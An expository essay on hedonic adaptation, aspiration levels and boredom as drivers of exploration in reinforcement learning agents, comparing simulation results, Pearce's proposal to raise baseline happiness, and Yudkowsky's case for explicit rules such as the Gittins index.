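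The thresholds can reach these positions if, whenever a reward falls between two of them, both move a small fixed distance towards each other. Intervals that receive many rewards shrink and their neighbours grow, until all intervals receive about the same share. The agent only has to register which interval each reward fell into, and doesn't need to know the distribution.

Robson and colleagues simulated this rule with nine thresholds and 100,000 rewards between 0 and 1. For the first 20,000, every value was equally likely. High values then became much more common, and the average reward rose from 0.5 to 0.83. Average satisfaction rose sharply and then fell back to its original level, although the rewards stayed high. A reward of 0.5, which used to be in the middle of the scale, now gave the lowest level of satisfaction.

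Satisfaction returns all the way to its old level because this rule minimises the number of mistakes, regardless of their size. But confusing 10 with 90 is worse than confusing 62 with 63, so Robson and colleagues also studied a rule that gives larger mistakes more weight. Under that rule, average satisfaction can settle above or below its old level, so the hedonic treadmill need not be complete.

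How far the thresholds move each time determines the speed of adaptation. Large movements adjust the scale quickly but keep it unsteady, while small ones are accurate but slow. Robson and colleagues conclude that adaptation should be slow when circumstances rarely change and fast when they change often. This would explain why people take years to get used to a new place but adjust much faster to the stakes in a poker game.

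A delay in adaptation also makes improvement pleasant. Because the thresholds lag behind rewards, the typical reward feels good when rewards rise steadily and bad when they fall steadily. A rising series can therefore bring more satisfaction than a falling one with higher rewards. Robson and Robalino suggest that this helps explain why wages rise with years of service even for long-distance bus drivers, who seem to have little room to get better at their work. Unlike the people in the original treadmill theory, an agent in this model has a reason to keep striving even if it correctly foresees its own adaptation.

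### How well feelings resemble an instrument

Robson and Robalino support the measurement account with an experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz. Two monkeys chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each monkey valued each amount. The resulting curves were S-shaped. When the monkeys received juice unexpectedly, their dopamine neurons fired at rates that followed similar curves. This suggests that the brain represents value as a physical quantity, which must have limited precision. The experiment is weaker evidence about pleasure, because dopamine is tied more closely to wanting than to liking. Robson and Robalino are also more tentative about extending their model to happiness.

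*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* objects that researchers have treated hedonic adaptation too much like the adjustment of a sense organ, when people also adapt through judgment, coping strategies and the support of others. For example, someone who loses their hearing may learn sign language and make friends who use it. They feel better partly because their life has improved, which a moving-scale model doesn't describe. Limited precision may therefore explain only some of what psychologists call hedonic adaptation.

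Even where the account applies, it mainly explains how agents choose well among known options. An agent whose scale is centred on 65 can tell a reward of 62 from one of 68 if it comes across both. Adaptation affects exploration only if the agent also responds to a disappointing reward by looking for another option.

### How high to aim

An agent can use an aspiration level to regulate how much it explores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes an agent that explores more randomly the further its aspiration level is above its highest estimated action value. Once an action's estimated value exceeds the aspiration level, the agent stops exploring and keeps choosing the best action it knows.

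How high the level should be depends on how long the agent has. Suppose each new option pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent tries one per round until it finds one that meets its aspiration level. It then keeps that option for the remaining rounds. The expected totals are:

| Rounds | Aspiration level 50 | Aspiration level 80 | Aspiration level 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
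| 5 | 327 | 316 | 273 |
| 20 | 1,450 | 1,602 | 1,341 |
| 200 | 14,950 | 17,800 | 18,550 |

An agent with a level of 95 needs 20 tries on average to find an acceptable option, which is worthwhile only in a long game. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. The best level is above the average reward and rises with the time available, but it stays finite if time is limited.

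### An agent that is hard to please

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether expectations and aspirations help an agent learn. Their agents learn from the subjective reward

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ),

where r is the objective reward, Q is the agent's estimated value for the action it has just taken, and ρ is its aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The term r − Q represents adaptation, with Q in the role of the adaptation level. The term r − ρ represents comparison with a standard that past rewards don't change.

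Dubey and colleagues acted as the designer. For each type of environment, they searched 1,330 combinations of weights and a range of aspiration levels to find the agent that collected the most objective reward. All the agents usually chose the action with the highest estimated value, but acted at random with a small fixed probability.

A row of four squares shows how comparison helps. The agent starts on the first square, and food on the fourth gives a reward of 1. The other squares give 0, and all the agent's estimates start at 0. An agent that learns only from objective reward receives none on the first two squares, so its estimates stay at 0. On the second square, it is as likely to go back as to go on.

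Suppose the agent instead has an aspiration level of 0.95 and learns only from the difference between its reward and that level. On the first square it receives 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so its estimate for that square falls below 0. Its estimate for the second square is still 0, so it moves there. The same happens on the second and third squares, which brings it to the fourth. There it receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, its first positive reward, and stays. Each square that falls short of the aspiration level ends up with a lower estimate than the untried squares, much as if the untried squares had started with high estimates.

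The main experiments used a grid of seven squares by seven, with walls, poisoned squares and squares that were hard to leave. The scores below are the average objective reward that the best agent of each kind collected over its lifetime:

| Environment | Objective reward only | Adaptation only | Comparison only | Adaptation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
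| Food stays put, but reaching it sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

When the food stayed put, nearly all the benefit came from comparison. Adaptation alone did little better than objective reward, and adding it to comparison brought no improvement. When the food moved, adaptation helped considerably on its own and slightly improved on comparison.

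### Letting go of an old reward

Adaptation helps when the food moves because it keeps the agent from valuing the old location too highly. Suppose an agent stays at the food, receiving a reward of 1 at every step, until its estimates settle. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used, an agent that learns only from objective reward values the food square at 100. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives 0.05 at every step instead and values the square at 5. If the agent also adapts, with equal weight on adaptation and comparison, the value settles at 1.04.

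Suppose the food then disappears, and the agent corrects its estimates by a tenth of each prediction error. If the adapting agent stays where it is, its estimate falls to 0 after 7 steps. With comparison alone, this takes 52 steps. An agent that learns from objective reward still has an estimate of about 50 after 693 steps, because its prediction errors shrink along with the estimate. It therefore keeps returning to the empty square.

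In *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), Petrowski and Gašić ran a similar experiment with simpler grids. When the food stayed in place, their agents scored 1,859 with objective reward, 1,973 with adaptation and 2,272 with comparison. When it moved, adaptation raised the score from 1,587 to 2,371. The benefits were proportionally smaller than in the original experiments but followed the same pattern.

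Petrowski and Gašić also added a penalty they call pain. In one version, the penalty barely changed with what happened to the agent, so it subtracted a nearly constant amount from each reward, much as a fixed aspiration level does. When they added this penalty to objective reward, the score with moving food rose from 1,587 to 4,143. This supports the idea that a constant subtraction can encourage useful exploration without adaptation.

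*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose needs became satisfied and then built up again. The study's registered prediction was that the returning needs would speed up learning. But agents with returning needs first solved the task after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs did not return, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' speed seems to have come from one-time rewards for reaching intermediate goals. Satiation differs from hedonic adaptation, but the result shows that a reward that fades and recovers doesn't necessarily improve exploration.

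### Slot machines and an explicit rule

Dubey and colleagues also tested their agents on ten slot-machine arms. The best arm paid 1 on average, and the others averaged between −1 and 0.9. Each arm's payments had a standard deviation of 1. Adaptation made almost no difference in these tests, so the researchers left it out and compared fixed aspiration levels with changing ones.

They also included an explicit rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payment so far, and the bonus is larger for arms that the agent has tried less often. The agent then plays the arm with the highest total. Over 5,000 plays, the average scores were:

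| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 4,384 |
| Fixed aspiration level | 4,649 |
| Rising aspiration level | 4,796 |
| UCB | 4,876 |

An agent that always played the best arm would average 5,000. Adding aspiration levels therefore closed much of the gap between the objective-reward agent's average and 5,000, but the explicit rule closed more of it.

Some of the benefit of an aspiration level may come from a weakness in the agent used for comparison. The objective-reward agent played at random 10% of the time throughout the game, while the agents with aspiration levels never did. A random play earns an average of 0.945 points less than the best arm, so about 500 of them lowered the agent's score by roughly 470 points, more than the whole difference between it and the best aspiration agent. Gradually reducing the random plays might have closed much of the gap.

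Aspiration levels had a clearer advantage when payoffs changed. In one test, the researchers shuffled the arms halfway through. The agent with a fixed aspiration level scored 4,561, compared with 4,191 for the objective-reward agent, and after the shuffle it also did better than UCB. But the standard UCB algorithm assumes that payoffs don't change, so this test doesn't show that aspiration levels are better than explicit rules in general.

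In another test, every arm's average reward drifted at random throughout the game. An agent with a fixed aspiration level scored 30,880, while an agent guided by objective reward alone scored 32,220. The best agent scored 34,609 with an aspiration level that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with every play.

A rising aspiration level helps here because it lowers the agent's estimate for the arm it is playing. The estimates for the other arms date from when the level was lower, and they don't fall until the agent plays those arms again. Once the current arm's estimate is declining steadily, it falls by about 0.005 per play relative to each neglected arm's estimate. Agrawal and colleagues' clock for neglected places has a similar effect. In this case, growing dissatisfaction roughly tracks how out of date the agent's knowledge is.

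### When high standards do harm

The agent with the rising aspiration level was the most successful, but its subjective reward fell. By the end of the game, its aspiration level had reached 26.5, although it had earned an average of only about 7 per play. Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple measure of happiness, and by that measure the agent became steadily less happy. They compare this to the distinction between wanting and liking, because the agent keeps pursuing rewards that it likes less and less. They acknowledge, however, that their model does not separate the two, since a single number both guides the agent's learning and represents its happiness.

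Sometimes dissatisfaction brings no benefit. When the researchers gave all ten arms similar average rewards, the objective-reward agent scored 4,792, the agent with a fixed aspiration level scored 4,786, and the agent with a changing one scored 4,791. The aspiration levels lowered subjective reward without improving the agents' choices. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing better.

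High standards can also make an agent avoid what it is looking for. In a larger, 13-by-13 grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to the start. Because the agent compared its rewards with a high standard, every visit to the start brought a small negative reward, and its estimate of the start's value kept falling. The food led straight back there, so it became less attractive too. One agent right next to the food learned to take three steps to reach it instead of one.

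Adaptation reduced this problem. Once the agent expected the start to be bad, a reward of 0 there was better than expected, so r − Q was positive and kept the estimate from falling too far. The benefit here came from getting used to something bad. Adaptation raised the average score from 132 to 145, but lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also gave a score of 145.

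The aspiration level has to suit the environment. If it is −0.1, an empty square gives a subjective reward of 0.1, and the agent may settle there without ever finding food. If it is too high, every square the agent visits seems terrible, and the agent learns a poor route. In the simulations, the agents that collected the most objective reward tended to be moderately unhappy.

Dubey and colleagues found suitable aspiration levels by testing many of them in the same kinds of environment that the agents would face. Real agents don't have this help. Rayo and Becker would set the level at what the agent could achieve, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to explore to find that out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* offers a partial solution. The designer still has to choose one overall target, but the agent then adjusts its own aspiration level in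 each situation according to whether it is meeting that target.

### If precision became cheap

On the measurement account, an optimized agent has less reason to adapt as its precision improves. With ten levels of satisfaction, re-centring the scale on rewards between 60 and 70 reduces mistakes from 50% to 5%. With a thousand levels spread evenly over 0 to 100, a hundred already lie between 60 and 70, so the agent makes mistakes only 0.5% of the time. Re-centring reduces this to 0.05%, which may not be worth the effort. Robson and colleagues accept this implication. In their model, people make mistakes only because they can't perceive small differences, and as their perception improves, their behaviour approaches that of the agents in standard economics.

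Dubey and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that evolution could have favoured expectations and comparisons for their learning advantages "regardless of the agent's constraints". This claim goes further than their simulations, which used agents that learn by trial and error without building a map of their surroundings. But greater precision alone would not replace the learning advantage. In the row of four squares, the agent that learns only from objective reward assigns a value of exactly 0 to both the square behind it and the square ahead, so storing those estimates more precisely would still give it no reason to go forward.

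## The case for keeping the signals but removing the misery

In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, the agents that collected the most objective reward tended to be moderately unhappy. Their unhappiness may drive them to explore, but the British philosopher David Pearce thinks a designer could get the same exploration without it. On his view, feelings guide behaviour by rising and falling with events, so they could guide it in the same way if the agent were much happier overall.

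### Gradients of bliss

*The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposes using genetic engineering and better drugs to replace pain and malaise with "a motivational system based on heritable gradients of bliss". Feelings would still respond to events, but even the worst of them would be pleasant. Pearce compares the hedonic treadmill to a thermostat that keeps returning people to a mediocre mood, and wants to set it higher.

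The proposal differs from wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly. Rats with electrodes in these circuits will press a lever for days, ignoring food and sleep. Their pleasure depends only on the lever, so it can't guide them to anything they need.

BLTC's *Utopian Neuroscience*, a later statement of Pearce's ideas, argues that a future version of boredom "needn't feel unpleasant to retain an analogous functional role", since a stale activity need only feel less interesting than a fascinating one. Suppose feelings now run from −10 to 10, with a dull meeting at −4 and a good conversation at 6. If every feeling rose by 25 points, the meeting would be at 21 and the conversation at 31. The conversation would still be 10 points better, and the worst possible feeling, at 15, would be better than today's best.

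Some critics object that people need bad experiences to appreciate good ones. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* gives Pearce's reply that some people are depressed all their lives. If they can be unhappy without happy periods for contrast, others could presumably be happy without unhappy ones.

Lifelong depression shows that a mood can stay far from neutral. But depressed people also tend to withdraw and give up easily, and manic people lose their judgment, as Pearce accepts, so mood and the quality of decisions change together in both cases. Pearce also points to people with naturally high moods who are not manic, but they may differ from others in many ways besides mood. A simulated agent provides a cleaner test because a designer can raise its rewards and change nothing else.

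### Adding the same amount to every reward

Suppose a task never ends and a designer adds a constant c to every reward. With a discount factor of γ, the agent gains c now, γ × c at the next step, γ² × c at the step after that, and so on. These gains add up to

c ÷ (1 − γ).

Adding this amount to every course of action leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the best choice stays the same. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) uses the same formula.

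A fixed aspiration level is a constant of this kind. A level of 0.95 subtracts 0.95 from every reward, so c is −0.95. If γ is 0.99, the formula gives −0.95 ÷ 0.01 = −95. A food square that gives a reward of 1 at every step is then worth 5 instead of 100, as in the earlier example, and an empty square that the agent never leaves is worth −95 instead of 0. The food square is worth 100 more than the empty one with or without the aspiration level.

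An agent that knew these values would therefore behave the same at any aspiration level. But Dubey and colleagues' agents had to learn them, starting with every estimate at 0. The aspiration level encouraged exploration because it lowered the rewards but not those starting estimates.

### Three agents that explore alike

If the designer changes both, the effect disappears. The agents use Q-learning, a method that corrects each estimate by a fraction of the prediction error

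reward + γ × (best estimate at the next step) − (current estimate).

Suppose the designer adds c to every reward and c ÷ (1 − γ) to every starting estimate. In the prediction error, the reward rises by c and the discounted next estimate by γ × c ÷ (1 − γ), while the current estimate, which is subtracted, rises by c ÷ (1 − γ). These changes cancel, so the prediction error stays the same, and every estimate remains c ÷ (1 − γ) above its old value. An agent that chooses by comparing its estimates will therefore make the same choices, provided that any random choices also come out the same.

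The table shows three such agents in the row of four squares with food at the end. The dissatisfied agent has an aspiration level of 0.95. The plain agent learns from objective reward alone but starts with high estimates. The blissful agent receives a bonus of 10 at every step.

| | Dissatisfied | Plain | Blissful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0 | 95 | 1,095 |
| Subjective reward on an empty square | −0.95 | 0 | 10 |
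| Subjective reward at the food | 0.05 | 1 | 11 |
| First prediction error on an empty square | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| First prediction error at the food | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Final estimate for staying at the food | 5 | 100 | 1,100 |

All three agents move along the row and stay at the food. They would also respond the same way if the food disappeared. The dissatisfied agent's estimate for the empty square takes 52 steps to fall from 5 to 0, the value it gives to anything it hasn't tried, and the plain agent's takes the same 52 steps to fall from 100 to 95. If happiness is subjective reward, as Dubey and colleagues assume for simplicity, the blissful agent is far happier than the dissatisfied one and explores just as well, which is a small-scale version of what Pearce proposes.

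The starting estimates are essential. If the designer gave an agent the bonus of 10 but left its estimates at 0, the first empty square would seem wonderful and the untried squares worthless by comparison. The agent would stay where it was, apart from occasional random moves. An agent that feels wonderful where it is will keep exploring only if it expects to feel at least as wonderful elsewhere.

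Pearce's critics raise a similar worry about people, that a blissful civilization would stagnate. *Utopian Neuroscience* concedes that lifelong serenity might have this effect. It suggests favouring forms of well-being linked to dopamine, which tend to increase curiosity and novelty-seeking, though it warns that these have pitfalls of their own. This would strengthen people's motive to explore as well as make them feel better. HedWeb's *Objections* adds that even a severely suboptimal state of bliss would be ethically better than the present, which may be true but doesn't help an agent designed for performance.

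### Why Dubey and colleagues reached a different conclusion

Optimistic initialization is a standard way to encourage exploration by starting an agent with high estimates. In their supplement, Dubey and colleagues report that comparing rewards with an aspiration level can't be reduced to this method. However, the algebra above shows that the reduction does work for an agent with a fixed aspiration level and no adaptation.

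The two results are compatible if the optimistic agents in the supplement started from other values. A plain agent behaves identically to a comparison agent only if its starting estimate equals the aspiration level divided by 1 − γ, and if the two agents share the same learning rate and frequency of random moves. When the food stayed in one place and the agent could stay with it, the best comparison agent had an aspiration level of 0.9. With γ at 0.99, a plain agent would have to start at 90 to match it. A designer might easily choose a lower value such as 1, the largest reward available in a single step, but this corresponds to an aspiration level of only 0.01.

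The reduction also fails for adaptation, which changes the gaps between estimates. Because an adapting agent subtracts its current estimate from its reward, the estimate appears twice in the prediction error when adaptation has a weight of 1:

reward + γ × (best estimate at the next step) − 2 × (current estimate).

Dividing this by 2 gives the prediction error of an ordinary agent with half the rewards and half the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the adapting agent behaves as though its discount factor were 0.495 and it learned twice as fast. A reward ten steps away normally keeps 90% of its value, but here it keeps less than 0.1%. High starting estimates can't reproduce such a short horizon.

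Adaptation also makes it harder to raise an agent's mood. Suppose the designer gives this agent a bonus of 10 at every step. To keep its behaviour the same, the designer must also raise its starting estimates by 10 ÷ (2 − 0.99), or about 9.9. But the agent subtracts its estimate from its reward, so its subjective reward rises by only 0.1. To raise it by 10, the designer would need a bonus of 1,010, or would have to add the bonus where adaptation couldn't cancel it. This fits Pearce's claim that longer lives, greater intelligence and new technologies will not make people much happier unless they also recalibrate the hedonic treadmill.

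### Where a higher level changes behaviour

A constant bonus can change an agent's choices if the agent can end the task. Suppose a room's exit gives a reward of 10 and everything else in the room gives none. Leaving at once is worth 10 and staying forever is worth 0. If the agent also receives 1 for every step it takes, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99, leaving at once is worth 11 and staying forever is worth 100, so the agent never leaves. The designer can fix this by adding 99 to the exit reward, which replaces the later bonuses the agent gives up by leaving.

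An agent that dies can't be compensated for the good feelings it would have had. A creature that feels blissful at every moment therefore has more to lose from death than one that feels neutral, and may avoid exploring dangerous places that would have been worth the risk. This problem doesn't arise in a task of fixed length, because the agent receives the same number of reward bonuses whatever it does.

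Changing aspirations are another exception. In the slot-machine game with drifting payoffs, the best agent's rising aspiration level kept lowering its estimate for the current arm. A single adjustment to the starting estimates can't reproduce that effect. The aspiration level reached 26.5 by the end of the game, so the designer could still have kept the agent's subjective reward from ever falling below its objective reward by adding a bonus of 26.5 to every play and raising the starting estimates to match. But if the game and the rise in aspirations both went on forever, no constant bonus would be large enough.

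Feelings may also have limits, as in Rayo and Becker's model. Suppose an agent has ten levels of satisfaction and its designer restricts it to the top five. Even if those five divide the available rewards as well as possible, the agent will choose the worse of two rewards 10% of the time instead of 5%, because it has fewer levels to distinguish them.

Pearce's answer is to raise the maximum intensity of pleasure. *Utopian Neuroscience* suggests adding receptors for the brain's natural opioids, and argues that the range of feeling could become wider. Whether this would preserve fine distinctions is an empirical question, because a brain capable of more pleasure could still be worse at telling two pleasures apart if its signals became noisier as they grew stronger.

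### Making bad news count for less

A designer might instead try to remove misery by weakening an agent's response to bad events. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, simulated something close to this with 400 agents foraging on a map. Each agent's momentary happiness rises when it finds food and falls as it uses energy. Its longer-term happiness is its average momentary happiness over recent days, adjusted for each rise and fall. Together, the two determine its motivation. When its motivation is above its recent average, the agent travels further in a random direction. Otherwise, it searches nearby. At the end of each generation, the more successful half reproduce and pass on their traits.

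Gao and Edelman ran an experiment in which half the agents had a positive outlook, meaning that rises in momentary happiness affected their longer-term happiness four times as strongly as falls. The other half had a negative outlook, so falls affected them four times as strongly as rises. Agents with a positive outlook came to dominate on all four maps, which ranged from scarce to abundant food. But when 70% of the items on the maps were poisonous, agents with a negative outlook dominated on all four. When only 10% were poisonous, the results were much like those without poison.

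A positive outlook was an advantage except in very harsh conditions, presumably because it led agents to travel further, which helps when most of what they find is food. The agents couldn't learn during their lives, so one born on a poisonous map with a positive outlook kept that outlook until it died. An agent that could learn might have become more cautious.

The experiment doesn't test Pearce's proposal directly, because a positive outlook here means giving more weight to good changes than to bad ones, rather than being happier overall. If every agent's momentary happiness rose by the same constant, each agent's motivation would rise, but so would the recent average that the model compares it with, so the agents would make exactly the same journeys. Reducing the weight of bad changes did alter behaviour, and it was harmful on the poisonous maps. A designer who wants to remove misery without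 affecting performance would therefore do better to raise all feelings equally than to dull the bad ones.

### If happiness is prediction error

The three agents in the table have very different subjective rewards but identical prediction errors. Daswani and Leike define happiness as the prediction error and treat reward as mere pleasure. On their definition, the blissful agent is no happier than the dissatisfied one.

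"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" illustrates the difference between pleasure and happiness with a passenger named Mary, who receives a free drink on a plane just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink gives her pleasure, but she is unhappy because she now expects a much worse future. One reason the paper gives for its definition is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's problem, so it shouldn't change the agent's happiness either.

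Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Only luck and pessimism can make an agent happy, and luck averages out. To stay happy, an agent must therefore keep expecting less than it gets and never learn from the difference. For example, if rewards are never below 0 and γ is 0.99, a designer could fix all of an agent's estimates at −1. Its prediction error would then be the reward plus 0.01, so it would be pleasantly surprised at every step. But it would value every option equally and have no basis for choosing.

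Pessimism can also prevent happiness. In another of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 0 for staying in one place, or −1 for moving to a second place, where it will then receive 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent moves, is unhappy for one step, and is then happy until its estimates become accurate.

This is a serious objection to Pearce if happiness is prediction error. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) gives some support to that view. Participants chose between sure amounts and gambles, and rated their happiness every few rounds. Their ratings depended on recent expectations and on how far results differed from them. The researchers replicated this with 18,420 people on a smartphone app.

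Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the smartphone data. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.56 on average, while a model that equated happiness with reward reached 0.59. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which makes reward and prediction error hard to tell apart. A better test would give people steady, fully predictable rewards at different levels.

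Daswani and Leike also acknowledge that their definition doesn't explain why people have different set points. If happiness were only prediction error, a person could stay happier than others for decades only by underestimating life the whole time. They suggest that brain chemistry might shift each person's baseline. That would allow for Pearce's proposal, since a designer could raise the baseline and keep the prediction errors that guide learning. But under their definition, a higher baseline wouldn't remove disappointment. All three agents in the table learned to leave the empty squares because the squares were worse than they expected, and the blissful agent was as disappointed as the others.

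### When boredom is the correct response

Pearce is concerned with how boredom feels. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, separates that feeling from whether a life is objectively boring. He imagines a future in which advanced AI has solved the world's practical problems and human effort is unnecessary. People there could switch off the feeling of boredom, but their lives might still contain nothing interesting. A person who happily counted the same blades of grass for a thousand years would not be bored, but many people would still think something was missing.

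According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. One of his suggestions is that people could slightly change their criteria for what is interesting whenever they ran out. Bostrom's book also asks whether very long lives and enormous populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) says this discussion convinced him that he was confused.

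It is hard to say what makes a life objectively boring. An essay in Philosophy Now points out that repetition isn't enough, since people enjoy jigsaw puzzles and painting by numbers. Yudkowsky holds, on Overcoming Bias, that people value novelty for its own sake. If he is right, a life without novelty would lack something even if it felt wonderful.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that boredom can be justified in a 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, named after a play about a woman who has taken an elixir of life. She has been physically 42 for three centuries and finds everything cold and joyless. Williams argued that categorical desires give people a reason to go on living. These desires, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a book, don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive anyway. He thought that anyone with a recognizable character has a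 limited set of them, which would eventually run out in an endless life. Boredom would then be an accurate perception of how little was left, and removing it would hide the problem without solving it.

Jeremy Wisnewski replied that some categorical desires can revive. A musician who has tired of the piano might long to play again after fifty years away, so an immortal life could include empty periods without becoming permanently empty. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, defends Williams and disputes the thought experiments Wisnewski relied on. *Eternity, Boredom, and One’s Part-Whole-Reality Conception* argues that what prevents boredom in ordinary lives could also make an eternal life desirable under certain conditions.

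Wisnewski's reply is more convincing if the world keeps changing, as the neglected options do in Agrawal and colleagues' model. The musician might return to find new music and instruments. In a fixed world, renewed interest would have to come from forgetting or changes in the person. Williams could object that someone who changed enough to find everything fresh would no longer be the same person in the way that matters to them.

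The disagreement over editing out boredom extends beyond debates about immortality. *Utopic Nightmares* imagines people with complete control over their emotions and suggests that, if this made life too predictable to be exciting, they could edit that reaction too. *Against Against Boredom* replies with a simple moral theory under which eliminating boredom would be objectionable.

Williams's argument is weaker for an agent designed for performance than for people. If an agent really had nothing left to learn and nothing better to do, looking elsewhere would have no value, and the agent would lose no reward by switching boredom off. But an agent can rarely be sure that its options have run out. Williams observed that a failure to be bored may be a sign of not noticing enough. The blissful agent in the table avoids that mistake only because it still registers that the empty square is worse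 than it expected.

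## The case for replacing feelings with explicit exploration rules

Pearce would still let feelings decide when people look for something new, but would make those feelings pleasant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that an efficient agent could explore without feelings. Any agent with limited time has to balance exploring and exploiting, but he thought boredom was not the most efficient way to do so.

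### Searching without tedium

Yudkowsky asks how an AI would behave if its only goal were to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put many of its resources into finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the improvements got smaller, it would shift resources from searching to production, repeating the best method it had found without ever getting bored.

A simple game shows why an agent should search less over time. Each new option pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent can always go back to the best option it has found. A new option pays 50 on average, so trying one means giving up the difference between 50 and the best payment so far. In return, the agent may find a better option that it can use in every later round.

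| Best payment so far | Immediate cost of trying another | Expected gain in each later round | Later rounds needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 90 | 40 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 99 | 49 | 0.005 | 9,800 |

With 1,000 rounds left, an agent should keep looking for a better option if its best one yields 90 and settle if it yields 99. Once it settles, it never has a reason to start looking again, because its best option stays the same and the number of remaining rounds only falls. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they too have less time to use whatever they discover.

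*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more extravagant example. A superintelligent AI wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't work out the best recipe in advance. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them over a million years trying every plausible kind of cheesecake. It would then make the best one until the end of time. The example assumes the AI's tastes stay the same once it has learned them. If they drifted, the AI would have to recheck its rejected recipes from time to time, like the agent with the drifting slot machine.

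### What each side means by boredom

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people give up boredom. He thinks evolution gave people boredom to make them explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. People want to get bored with playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colours change slightly each time, but not with breathing or learning from evidence. A future full of paperclip makers would be efficient, but it would lack the kind of novelty people want.

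Tim Tyler replied in the comments that efficient searchers do get bored. He used "boredom" to mean a tendency to avoid repeatedly sampling the same region while most of the search space is unexplored. Tyler regarded this as a universal instrumental value, meaning something useful for almost any goal, because an agent that keeps repeating itself is unlikely to achieve its goals. In his view, the paperclip maker seems immune to boredom only because it has exhausted its search space. He also argued that a gold-mining agent would never tire of digging but would tire of unprofitable research.

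Yudkowsky later accepted that ideal agents would converge on one solution to the exploration problem, but said that this solution would lead to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had given little argument for this. They disagree about how good that future would be, but both expect an ideal agent to search as long as searching is worthwhile and then stop.

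The economist Robin Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's claim about people because many seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. He suggested that when they do want novelty, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it. Yudkowsky answered that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, since the same people presumably don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Both relied only on everyday observations. Even if Hanson is right, that doesn't weaken the case for explicit rules, because people who care little about novelty would lose less by replacing boredom.

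*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity: behaviours that help an agent understand the world, the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours, and something people value for its own sake. Boredom divides in the same way. Tyler's claim is about behaviour, while Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about what people value. An agent could have the useful behaviour without the drive or the value, as long as it had a rule for when to explore.

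### The Gittins index

The best possible rule is known for one important class of problems. It relies on the Gittins index, named after the British mathematician John Gittins. The index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed payment per round that would make an agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price worth paying to keep playing.

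The earlier choice between a sure reward and an untried option that yields either 10 or 0 shows how to calculate it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the sure payment is g. Taking g forever is worth 10g. Trying the other option yields 5 on average now. From the next round on, the agent has an even chance of receiving 10 in every round, which is worth 100, and an even chance of going back to g, which is worth 10g. The agent is indifferent when

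10g = 5 + 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 10g),

which gives a g of 9.09. The untried option therefore beats any sure payment below 9.09, even though its average reward is 5. The difference reflects the value of information. If the discount factor is one third, the same calculation gives exactly 6, which is why trying the unknown option was better than a sure 6 only above that figure.

In 1979 Gittins published a proof that an agent with several such options does best by always playing the one with the highest index. Scully and Terenin (2025) recount in *The Gittins Index* that when one researcher heard of a solution, he replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

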